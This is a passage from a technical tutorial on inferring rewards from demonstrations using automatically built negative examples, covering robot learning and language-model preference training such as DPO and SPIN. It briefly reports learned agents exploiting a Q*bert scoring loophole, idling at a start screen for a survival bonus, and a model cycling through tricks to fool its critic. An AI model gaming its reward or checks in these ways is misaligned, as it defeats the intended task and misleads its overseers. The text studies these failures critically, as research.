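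Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with five tools. Each of five demonstrators knew how to use one tool and made incorrect calls in place of the other four. With data from all five demonstrators, the learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The weak point is that someone has to supply ε, and a value that is too small can exclude the true reward. If ε is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large value and reducing it while checking performance on separate data.

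### Interventions

When a supervisor grabs the wheel, the recording contains both the action the learner was about to take and the one the supervisor took instead in the same state. The learner's action was clearly likely, since the learner chose it, and the supervisor thought it bad enough to stop. An intervention therefore comes close to meeting both halves of Armstrong's criterion without anyone calculating probabilities or losses. The shared state also makes the comparison narrower than one between two whole trips.

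Because of this selection, the learner in Larian and colleagues' lava experiment learned more from emergency stops than from rankings of random trajectories. As the learner improves, the interventions also shift to the mistakes it still makes.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, train directly on these pairs, with no reward from the environment. Their method gives high values to the person's actions and low values to the actions the person overrode. It then spreads these values to unlabelled actions using temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of each action from the value of what follows it.

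For example, suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and spread backward with a discount factor of 0.9. At a junction, the supervisor overrides a wrong-way turn (−1) and takes the main road (+1). The street leading to that junction gets a value of 0.9, because the learner can still take the main road. If a supervisor has overridden every exit from another street, that street gets −0.9. The learner can then learn that the real mistake was entering that street, even though no one intervened at that point.

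Peng and colleagues tested the method with people using several kinds of control device, on tasks that included driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. But the method learns Q-values rather than a reward, so using those values on a different road network would raise the problem that Rawat and Rust found with rewards based on choice frequencies.

Like a spoken warning, an intervention doesn't show how bad the action was, only that it seemed worse than the trouble of taking over.

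#### Late interventions

People take time to react. If the learner acts ten times a second, a supervisor who takes one second to respond will override the tenth action after the mistake. Suppose the car turns into the one-way street and the supervisor brakes a second later. The data then records "keep going" as the overridden action and the turn as an action nobody objected to. A learner that treats only the overridden action as a mistake will learn to stop partway down one-way streets, not to avoid turning into them.

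*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) reduces the delay by showing the person the learner's predicted path over the next several steps, so they can take over before the mistake. When they do, the method predicts which states the learner would have reached without them and records a preference for the person's action over the learner's in each one. One intervention thus produces many negative examples, including some in dangerous states that the learner never entered.

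The extra labels assume that the same correction would still be right further along. That seems reasonable for braking but less so for turning left, which may be right at a junction and wrong 20 metres beyond it. Predicting too far ahead would therefore presumably add false labels.

A more cautious option would be to borrow Chou and colleagues' condition for rejected paths and assume only that *at least one* of the last 10 or 20 actions was wrong. Other trips could then show which actions were acceptable. For example, if the supervisor has often let the car approach the same junction, the approach probably wasn't the problem.

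#### What silence means

Most of the time the supervisor does nothing, but this doesn't mean that every action without an objection is correct. People also stay silent because they didn't notice a mistake, were too slow to react, or didn't think it was worth correcting. A supervisor probably wouldn't object to the side street, since taking it loses only one point. Proxy value propagation avoids treating silence as approval by leaving actions that drew no objection unlabelled.

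If we know roughly how much of a burden taking over is, silence from an attentive supervisor suggests that the loss from the action was smaller than that burden. Silence therefore sets an upper limit on the loss and an intervention sets a lower one, which is the same kind of information as Kim and colleagues' ε.

A supervisor's silence is stronger evidence that a turn is acceptable when the supervisor catches mistakes more reliably. Suppose a turn is equally likely to be acceptable or seriously wrong, and the supervisor never objects to an acceptable one. If they catch 80% of serious mistakes, one silence lowers the probability that the turn is wrong from 50% to 17%, and three silences lower it to under 1%. If they catch only 20%, one silence lowers it to 44% and three to 34%.

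These figures depend on the supervisor having an independent chance of noticing the mistake on each trip. A supervisor who doesn't know the street is one-way will say nothing every time, so a hundred silent trips would be no more reassuring than one.

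## Generating negatives automatically

A program can generate thousands of negatives, more than a supervisor could identify by watching trips. But since nobody has judged these negatives, each method needs some other reason to think they are worse than the demonstrations. In constraint inference, the nominal reward provides that reason. The methods below don't use a nominal reward and rely on rougher assumptions.

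### Adding noise

A driver who takes some turns at random will usually get home later and break more rules. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, built a method on this called D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation):

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Choose several noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each step, the policy takes a random action with probability ε and the copied action otherwise.
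3. Record several trajectories at each level.
4. Rank every trajectory above all those with more noise.
5. Train a reward on this ranking, then train a new policy to maximise the reward.

Step 5 minimises a ranking loss over pairs of trajectories, where τ⁺ has less noise than τ⁻:

L = −average of log [exp(R(τ⁺)) / (exp(R(τ⁺)) + exp(R(τ⁻)))]

R(τ) is the total learned reward of a trajectory, so this is the softmax model for a choice between two options. A moderately noisy trajectory is a negative example when paired with a clean one and a positive example when paired with a very noisy one. The ranking therefore includes comparisons between bad and worse behaviour, which demonstrations alone can't provide.

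Suppose the copied commuter makes three trips (the numbers are invented):

| Noise | Minutes | Schools | Wrong-way streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 19 | 1 | 2 |

If all the weights start at zero, the learner gives each pair even odds and the average loss is 0.693. One gradient step of size 0.1 changes the weights to −0.233 for minutes, −0.033 for schools and −0.067 for wrong-way streets. The loss falls to 0.28, and the learner now ranks all three trips correctly.

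All three weights have the right sign, without any labeling. But the penalty for a wrong-way street is equivalent to about 17 seconds of driving, when it should be 50 minutes. More training on these trips can't correct this. Each update adds a multiple of the difference between two trips, and no two trips differ by more than one wrong-way street for every two minutes of difference in driving time, so the penalty can never exceed half a minute. Adding noise helps identify which features are common in bad driving, but it provides little information about how much each one matters.

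#### Results

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on seven Atari games and two simulated robots. Programs that had only partly learned the task provided ten demonstrations for each game and one for each robot. The table gives scores for six of the nine tasks, and its last three columns show the best of three training runs. A later subsection covers the adversarial method.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Copying | Adversarial imitation | D-REX |
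|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | 188 | −116 | 85 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 7,220 |
| Enduro | 86 | 134 | 83 | 62 | 248 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 554 | 801 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. Its largest gain was on Q\*bert, where it scored 22,544 against a best demonstration of 850, but it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

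In many Atari games, staying alive earns a good score, so the learned reward might have done little more than reward survival. To check, Brown and colleagues trained another program with a reward of +1 for every step. It scored 17,074 on Q\*bert, so survival probably explains much of the learned reward's result on that game. On Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive by doing nothing, it scored 0 and 1.

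#### When more noise isn't worse

The argument for the ranking is a count of mistakes. If the copied policy picks the best action with probability b and there are many possible actions, a trajectory of T steps contains on average

T(1 − b(1 − ε))

mistakes. With 20 decisions and b = 0.9, that is 2 mistakes without noise, 11 at 50% noise and 20 at 100%. If b is close to zero, noise makes hardly any difference and the ranking is meaningless. The count also treats every mistake as equally costly.

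Even in these games, the assumption sometimes failed. A copied policy with no noise often got stuck, for example by never launching a new ball in Breakout, so a little noise improved it. Brown and colleagues therefore set the lowest noise level for the games at 2%. They also found that the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen to collect it. They fixed this by adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. These negatives are handmade, and they would be wrong for a task in which doing nothing is the safest choice.

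The ranking also doesn't reflect how far apart the noise levels are. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) points out that noise levels of 0, 50 and 100% produce the same ranking as levels of 0, 1 and 100%, although 1% noise barely affects behaviour. Its method estimates how performance falls with noise and trains the reward on that curve instead of the ranking. According to *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023), the curve is a sigmoid with four parameters, so performance falls steeply over some range of noise and changes little outside it.

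In practice the true reward is unknown, so nobody can plot this curve. A quick check is to watch a few recordings from each noise level. If the noisier ones don't look worse, D-REX is learning from false labels.

### Perturbing states and actions

D-REX adds noise to a whole trajectory. A more local method moves one demonstrated state slightly and treats the result as worse. Luo, Xu and Ma (2019), in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, reason that the demonstrator would probably have gone to the nearby state if it were better.

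They use this to learn a value function V, which estimates the total future reward from each state. (The reward itself is known here, at −1 per step until the robot reaches its goal.) For a demonstrated state s and a randomly shifted copy s̃, the method minimises

(V(s) − λ|s − s̃| − V(s̃))²

so the value falls by λ for each unit of distance from the demonstration. If s has a value of −10 and λ is 2, a state half a unit away gets a target of −11. The robot then considers several actions close to the one it would copy, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one with the highest value. When it drifts off course, the demonstrated states have the highest values nearby, so it steers back towards them.

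With 100 demonstrations of a simulated arm picking up an object and moving it, plain copying succeeded 66.8% of the time and this method 75.7%. Without the shifted states, the method's success rate fell to 48.5%, because the value function overestimated the value of states outside its training data. On a task that involved pushing an object, the success rates were 37.3% for copying, 44.0% for the full method and 29.3% without the shifted states. The method's advantage over copying was smaller with 200 demonstrations.

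Luo and colleagues deliberately penalise unfamiliar states but not unfamiliar actions. A robot that has drifted off course may need an action that no demonstration contains, and penalising unfamiliar actions would discourage it from correcting its course.

The method assumes that the robot can recover from a small error, which it can't do at the edge of a cliff. It also uses distance as a measure of harm. On a road, a position one metre to the side might be in another safe lane or in the path of an oncoming lorry, and both would receive the same target. Distance is an even worse measure for camera images, since adding random noise to every pixel produces a grainy picture of the same good state. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest shifting a learned summary of the image instead.

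*Implicit behavioural cloning* samples negative actions. It learns a score f(s,a) for each action and, at each demonstrated state, contrasts the demonstrated action a\* with sampled alternatives a⁻, called counter-examples:

loss = −log [exp(f(s,a\*)) / (exp(f(s,a\*)) + Σ exp(f(s,a⁻)))]

The policy then takes the action with the highest score. Suppose a driver steers two degrees to the left. Counter-examples drawn from the steering wheel's whole range would mostly be violent swerves, which the model soon learns to reject. Counter-examples closer to two degrees teach it to steer more precisely, but some of them, such as 1.9 degrees, aren't mistakes. This matters little if the goal is only to copy the driver, but a learner that treated the scores as rewards would wrongly infer that the driver disliked 1.9 degrees.

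### Using the learner's own behaviour

Samples from a fixed distribution don't adapt to what the learner gets wrong. In *adversarial imitation*, the negatives come from the learner's current policy. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train a classifier D(s,a) to output 1 for the demonstrator's states and actions and 0 for the learner's. It does this by maximising the average of log D over the demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D) over the learner's behaviour.
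2. Train the policy to behave in ways that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's.

The negatives get harder because of step 2. The policy learns to produce trajectories that the classifier scores highly, so its next trajectories are hard negatives for that classifier. Once the classifier has learned to reject wrong-way driving, the policy stops doing it, and the remaining differences between the learner and the demonstrator are subtler.

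If p is the probability of an action under the demonstrator and q its probability under the learner, the best possible classifier outputs p/(p + q). One common choice of reward is log(D/(1 − D)), which is then log(p/q). Suppose the demonstrator always takes the main road:

| Learner's trips on the main road | Classifier output for the main road | Reward for the main road |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 2.3 |
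| 50% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The main road is equally good in every row, but its reward falls to zero as the learner improves. In the last row, half of the classifier's training data is correct trips labeled "wrong". Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has the same problem near the end of its run.

A perfect classifier would output 0.5 at this point. A neural network with limited data may instead find an accidental difference between the demonstrations and the learner's behaviour. If all the demonstrations happened in the morning and the learner drives in the evening, the classifier can tell them apart by the light, and the learner loses reward even when it drives home correctly. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) describes this failure, in which the classifier overfits to irrelevant features when a competent agent often completes the task. To avoid this,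 it treats the learner's behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

Adversarial imitation therefore assumes that the learner is still worse than the demonstrator. If the classifier still separates the two easily even though the learner succeeds just as often, that assumption may no longer hold.

### Editing recordings of success

All the methods so far need either a policy to run or a state that can be shifted by a small amount. Many robot datasets contain only videos, nearly all of them successful. Researchers use these to train general-purpose reward models, which are neural networks that watch a video, read an instruction and estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. A model that has seen only success tends to score failure highly too. One remedy is to turn the successes into failures by editing them:

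| Edit | Example | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Rewind | The robot grips a cup and lifts it, then the video runs backwards | Progress rises, then falls |
| Truncate | The video stops before the cup reaches the shelf | Partial progress |
| Relabel | The video is unchanged, but the instruction is now to wipe the shelf | No progress |

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) uses the first edit. In an ordinary video of T frames, the target for frame t is t/T. To simulate a failure, the method plays the video up to frame i and then adds the preceding k frames in reverse order. For a ten-frame video with i = 6 and k = 3, the targets are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The result looks rather like a robot picking up a cup and then dropping it. The method also pairs instructions with unrelated videos and sets the target to zero for every frame.

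To measure the effect of rewinding, they had the model score failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 simulated tasks it hadn't trained on. The rank correlation between its scores and the correct order was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without. In a separate test on five real tasks, an hour of reinforcement learning with the full model raised a two-armed robot's average success rate from 12% to 68%.

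#### Random negatives and near misses

A random negative pairs a video with an unrelated instruction. It trains the model to use the instruction, but the model can reject it without examining the video closely. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) also generates near misses. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "clean the pot on the stove" earns the lowest score, while an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf earns partial credit because the robot did move the pepper. To score the second instruction correctly, the model has to identify where the pepper ended up.

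They generate the instructions with language models, add truncated videos, and have another model reject examples whose score doesn't fit. The results below are average errors on a five-point scale, so lower is better:

| Training data | Whole test set | Robots' own attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without truncated videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any generated negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

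Generated negatives greatly reduced the error on the whole test set but made no real difference on robots' own attempts, which include natural failures. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues attribute this to what the training sets covered. All three contained natural failures from one type of robot, which were enough for that part of the test, and the generated negatives helped with the other robots and scenes. But most of the test set consists of successes and negatives made by the same editing process, although people checked the labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model's familiarity with the edits.

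Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, combined edited and natural failures. Their model learns to predict progress and also to pick the better of two videos. They tested how well it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in scenes it had never seen, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

| Training | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 |
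| Adding comparisons, without natural failures | 0.54 |
| Adding natural failures too | 0.64 |

So most of the improvement came from comparisons that used no natural failures, though natural failures also helped. Liang and colleagues also found that the RoboReward model often gave the top score to a robot that picked up the wrong object. On a simple task, reinforcement learning reached a success rate of 55% with RoboReward and 85% with their own model.

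#### Edits that don't produce failures

Each edit can also produce a false negative. Rewinding fails when running the task backwards doesn't undo it. For example, a reversed video of a robot stirring soup still shows it stirring soup. Relabelling fails when the video happens to satisfy the new instruction, so "put a vegetable in the pot" would be a poor negative for the pepper video. Truncating fails when the robot had already finished before the cut. Liang and colleagues noticed that operators sometimes go on recording after the task is complete, so they checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended. If a model gives low scores to truncated videos that look complete to a person, or high scores to ones that look incomplete, the cut points need checking first.

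### Learning to spot the edit

Unlike a recording of a success, an edited recording shows the task failing and also shows signs of editing. A model can reduce its training error by detecting either difference, and the signs of editing are often easier to detect. Relying on them instead of on the task failure is called *shortcut learning*.

When a video of a robot lifting a cup is rewound, the cup comes down still in the gripper, at the speed at which it was lifted. When a robot drops a cup, the cup falls freely and the gripper stays where it is. A model that has learned to recognise backward motion will penalise the rewound video but may miss the real drop.

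Noise has a similar side effect, since random actions make movements jerky. Suppose the three trips in the D-REX example also contained 0, 10 and 25 sudden swerves. The first update would then penalise a swerve more than three times as heavily as a minute and over twelve times as heavily as a wrong-way street, so a car that drove smoothly against the traffic would lose hardly any reward.

ReWiND provides direct evidence that a reward model can use frame position as a shortcut. In an unedited success, progress rises steadily with the frame number, so a model given that number can predict progress without using the image. Zhang, Luo and colleagues therefore mark the position of only the first frame. When they marked every frame, the correlation between the model's scores and progress in new successful demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but its score for ranking failed and successful attempts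 fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Testing only on successes would therefore have favored the worse model.

Other shortcuts depend on how the negatives were made. Truncated videos are shorter, so Liang and colleagues reduce every video to eight frames to stop the model from judging quality by length. Instructions typed by people contain spelling mistakes, such as "palce dishes in the dish rack", that generated ones mostly lack. RoboReward removes this clue by correcting the original instructions before training.

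#### Failures staged in a simulator

A more elaborate kind of editing changes what the robot does. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) rebuilds a real scene in a simulator, replays one successful demonstration, and spoils a single stage, for example by making the gripper fail to close, let go too early or put the object down in the wrong place. The recording is unchanged up to that point, so the result resembles a near miss. The simulator also scores the result by counting how many of five milestones the robot reached in order.

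They compared these recordings with three other sources of failure: a person guiding the robot's arm through a mistake, the robot's own attempts, and videos of people doing the task badly by hand. They used each source to adapt the Robometer model, then trained a robot with the adapted reward on three real tasks. The average success rate was 40% with the original reward and between 60% and 73% with the adapted ones. Guiding the arm gave the best average, but the sources that took less effort came close. On a pouring task, simulated failures raised success from 35% to 60%.

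Using more simulated failures didn't always help. With five recordings per task, plain graphics worked as well as realistic ones. With ten, realistic graphics improved the model further, while plain graphics made it worse than no adaptation. With 25 to 30, even realistic graphics made the model worse.

This could be because the model learned to treat anything that looks simulated as a failure, since 29 of the 30 simulated recordings for each task were failures. However, the experiment doesn't settle the cause, because larger sets also meant longer training and the two versions used different simulators. The robot's own attempts also did harm at 20 per task, even though they didn't look simulated. One precaution is to put more successes through the same simulator, so that its appearance no longer predicts the label.

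#### Testing on natural failures

A model that relies on shortcuts will do well on new negatives made in the same way, so it has to be tested on real failures. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with people's judgements of real robot attempts. One was ReWiND, retrained on a large collection of successful demonstrations and edited versions of them. The models agreed with people on 72 to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% for using tools, compared with 50% for guessing.

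In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high rewards because the lid was getting closer to the table. Tian and colleagues argue that altered successes can't represent the failures robots have in practice. But the comparison doesn't show that editing caused the problem, since a general-purpose model that they only prompted did about as badly.

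The prompted model's accuracy on simple tasks rose by about 8% when it was shown videos of real failures, but written descriptions of the same failures hardly helped. On pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10% only when the videos came with a reward for each moment, which showed the model when the attempt had gone wrong.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that existing test sets have few cases in which a convenient cue is misleading about the task, such as a robot that sweeps a rag across a table but leaves the stain. It introduces a set of 1,117 videos of robots' own attempts, including failures, retries and recoveries. The labels record when a robot loses progress, so the set can test whether a model trained on rewound videos recognises real setbacks.

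## Constructing rejected answers for language models

Developers of language models also have many examples of success and few of failure. For them, a demonstration is a prompt with a good answer, which a person or a stronger model wrote. The prompt corresponds to the state, and the answer is one action out of all the texts the model could have produced. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to copy these answers by minimising

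L = −average of log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x.

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the demonstrated answer, which lowers the total probability of all other answers. But its loss doesn't distinguish a good paraphrase of the demonstrated answer from an answer containing a made-up statistic. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, fine-tuned a model on only the better answer from each human comparison in a set. On new comparisons, the model still tended to give the worse answer a higher probability than the better one.

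### Turning demonstrations into comparisons

Adding a rejected answer y⁻ to a demonstrated answer y⁺ produces a comparison. A reward model r can learn from it by minimising the pairwise preference loss

L = −average of log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is D-REX's ranking loss, applied to answers instead of trajectories. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximize the reward minus λ times its KL divergence from a *reference model* π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from.

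Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The derivation has three steps:

1. For any reward, the best policy under that penalty is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x).
3. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when this reward goes into the pairwise loss.

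The result is

L = −average of log σ(λ log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − λ log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])

An answer's implied reward therefore depends on how much more likely it has become than it was under the reference model. As with hard negatives, a comparison has little effect once the model separates the two answers well. (Papers usually write β for λ, but it works the opposite way from the β in the softmax choice model, since a larger λ keeps the policy closer to the reference.)

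### Rejecting the model's own answers

The cheapest source of rejected answers is the model itself. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use it in a method called SPIN:

1. The current model answers the prompts in the fine-tuning dataset.
2. Each demonstrated answer becomes the chosen one, and the model's answer to the same prompt becomes the rejected one.
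3. The model trains on these pairs with a loss of the DPO form, using its previous version as the reference.
4. The new model writes the rejected answers for the next round.

One prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstrated answer has a disclaimer about current data and then suggests buses. The model's first answer gave exact percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking, which it had probably made up. After one round of SPIN, the model described the city's transport without any percentages.

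Chen and colleagues started from a seven-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on this dataset. Four rounds of SPIN raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas more supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset raised it by less than one point. One round did about as well as DPO with 62,000 comparisons rated by GPT-4. OpenAI's models generated the dialogues used as demonstrations, although the paper describes them as human, so SPIN was partly teaching a small model how its answers differed from a larger one's.

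Li and colleagues reached almost the same procedure from maximum entropy IRL. They look for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most likely, and its gradient is

(1/λ) × average of [∇r(x,y⁺) − ∇r(x,y⁻)]

where y⁻ is a sample from the current policy. This is the gradient that Ziebart and colleagues derived for routes, with the model's samples standing in for the sum over all possible trajectories. It gives a reason to reject the model's own answers even when they aren't bad, because they estimate what the current reward predicts.

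In theory, the samples should come from the latest model, so Li and colleagues tried refreshing them more often than SPIN does. On a seven-billion-parameter model, their best result was 61.03, compared with 61.02 for two rounds of SPIN and 59.48 for the starting model. Refreshing more often helped a smaller model slightly, but its total improvement was under half a point.

#### Learning from a handful of demonstrations

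SPIN used 50,000 prompts. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, wanted to teach a model one person's writing style from fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, saves the answers from every version of the model and ranks them:

demonstrations > latest version > earlier versions > first version

In each training batch, 70% of the comparisons pair a demonstration with an answer from the latest version of the model, 20% pair a demonstration with an answer from an older version, and 10% pair an answer from a newer version with one from an older version. The last kind relies on the assumption that the model improves from round to round, which is not guaranteed. D-REX relies on a similar assumption about noise.

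When GPT-4 judged which texts sounded more like each of 20 authors, DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, about 12 points more than supervised fine-tuning. In a study where 16 people compared emails without knowing which method had produced them, DITTO won 69% of its comparisons, fine-tuning won 55%, and GPT-4 prompted with the person's examples won 52%.

Shaikh and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method:

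| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No comparisons between model versions | 68.1% |
| No comparisons of demonstrations with older versions | 63.6% |
| All rejected answers sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

With few demonstrations, then, it matters a lot that the rejected answers are updated as the model changes. The last row is surprising, because SPIN updates its reference every round and does well. Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting. Updating the reference removes the limit that a fixed one puts on the model's total movement, so the model can drift a little further each round. This is presumably more dangerous with seven demonstrations than with 50,000.

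### Reasoning without a verifier

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, which requires a *verifier*, a program that checks the answers. Many tasks have expert answers but no verifier. Since 2025, researchers have adapted adversarial imitation to these tasks, using a classifier called a *critic*.

The obvious labels are "good" for everything the expert wrote and "bad" for everything the model wrote. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this teaches the critic to recognise writing style. They label solutions as follows instead:

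| Solution | Label |
|---|---|
| The expert's | Positive |
| The model's, with the same final answer as the expert's | Positive |
| The model's, with a different final answer | Negative |
| The expert's, with an error inserted | Negative |

Both styles now appear under both labels, so style alone no longer predicts the label. The labels are still imperfect, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

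Fanconi and colleagues tested the method with three models on three sets of questions. The most stable version, which scored only the end of each solution, beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases. It gained 14 to 16 points on school-level arithmetic problems but less than two points in the other four wins. A version that scored every token (a word or part of a word) was better at finding mistakes, locating an inserted error to within one token 48 to 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. But training on these scores was unreliable, and in one case accuracy was only 38%, compared with 86% for the version that scored only the end.

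Comparing final answers doesn't work for a poem. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead trains a critic that sees an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, and either judges which is the expert's or declares a tie. Half of the critic's training comparisons come from a store of earlier answers, because otherwise the model cycled through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic.

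They tested this method, called RARO, on number puzzles, harder maths problems and poetry, with GPT-5 judging the poems. The models had 1.5 billion parameters for the puzzles and seven billion for the rest:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Maths problems solved | Poems that beat the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
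| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The DPO row shows that automatically rejecting the model's own answers can make the model worse. In each round, Cai and colleagues paired the expert's answer with one from the model, much as SPIN does. On the maths problems, this lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 42.3% to 36.9%. They don't explain why, but a model that solves about 40% of such problems will often have a correct answer labelled as worse than the expert's.

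### Which sampled answer to reject

When a reward model is available, developers can sample several answers to each prompt and choose which to reject. The usual rule is to sample five and take the one with the highest reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they trained with this rule stopped improving or got worse as the number of samples increased from 5 to 200.

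Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards. They then picked seven answers: the highest, the lowest, and those nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairs and measured how often the models' answers beat a standard set of answers, after correcting for length.

The best rejected answer was usually the one at μ − 2σ, and the best chosen answer was at μ + 2σ or the maximum. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points above the usual rule. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6%. The answers in the second pair are harder to tell apart, but the rejected answer is nearly as good as the chosen one.

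Using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Another possible explanation, based on Armstrong's criterion, is that a mistake the model rarely makes isn't worth correcting. The lowest of 200 normally distributed rewards is on average about 2.7σ below the mean, so the model would rarely give such an answer.

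For practical use, they recommend rejecting the worst of five random samples and choosing the best of as many as the compute budget allows. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but with normally distributed rewards it averages only about 1.2σ below the mean. A fairly wide range of moderately bad answers may therefore work. With 400 samples per prompt, this rule scored 49.1% and the usual rule 42.0%. But other researchers had already reported 48.2% for the usual rule with five samples, only 0.9 points less than the new rule scored with 400.

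#### Does the rejected answer matter much?

*Finding the Sweet Spot* treats the position of the rejected answer as crucial. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) instead concludes that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve, and that the quality of the rejected answers may not always be critical. Once the chosen and rejected answers differ enough in quality, making the rejected answer worse should add little.

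The argument starts from the ideal solution to the DPO loss. If chosen answers come from a distribution p⁺ and rejected ones independently from p⁻, the solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [p⁺(y|x)/p⁻(y|x)]^(1/λ)

When λ is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, p⁻ and π_ref cancel and the trained model simply reproduces p⁺.

That result assumes unlimited data and rejected answers that cover everything the reference model might write. If developers reject only the worst answers, an ordinary mistake may never appear in either set. The ratio for that mistake is then undefined, and training on the comparisons doesn't directly teach the model to avoid it. This would explain why the position of the rejected answer mattered in Xiao and colleagues' results.

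Both papers recommend good chosen answers and a clear gap between chosen and rejected answers, so their practical disagreement is fairly small. They differ over whether exactly how bad the rejected answer is changes the results by a few points. When the chosen answer is a demonstration, however, its quality is fixed, so only the rejected answer can be improved. Xiao and colleagues chose from the model's own samples, so μ − 2σ may not be the best position for the rejected answer when the chosen answer comes from a much better writer.

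### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities, so the loss can fall while both the chosen and rejected answers become less likely. For example, the gap widens if the chosen answer drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. This does little harm if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, but the probability may instead go to answers with the opposite meaning.

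They demonstrated this by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The table gives the probability of the chosen word before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" to "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" to "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
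| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" to "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The first row is harmless. In the other two rows, the chosen and rejected words have similar meanings, and some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

#### A small example

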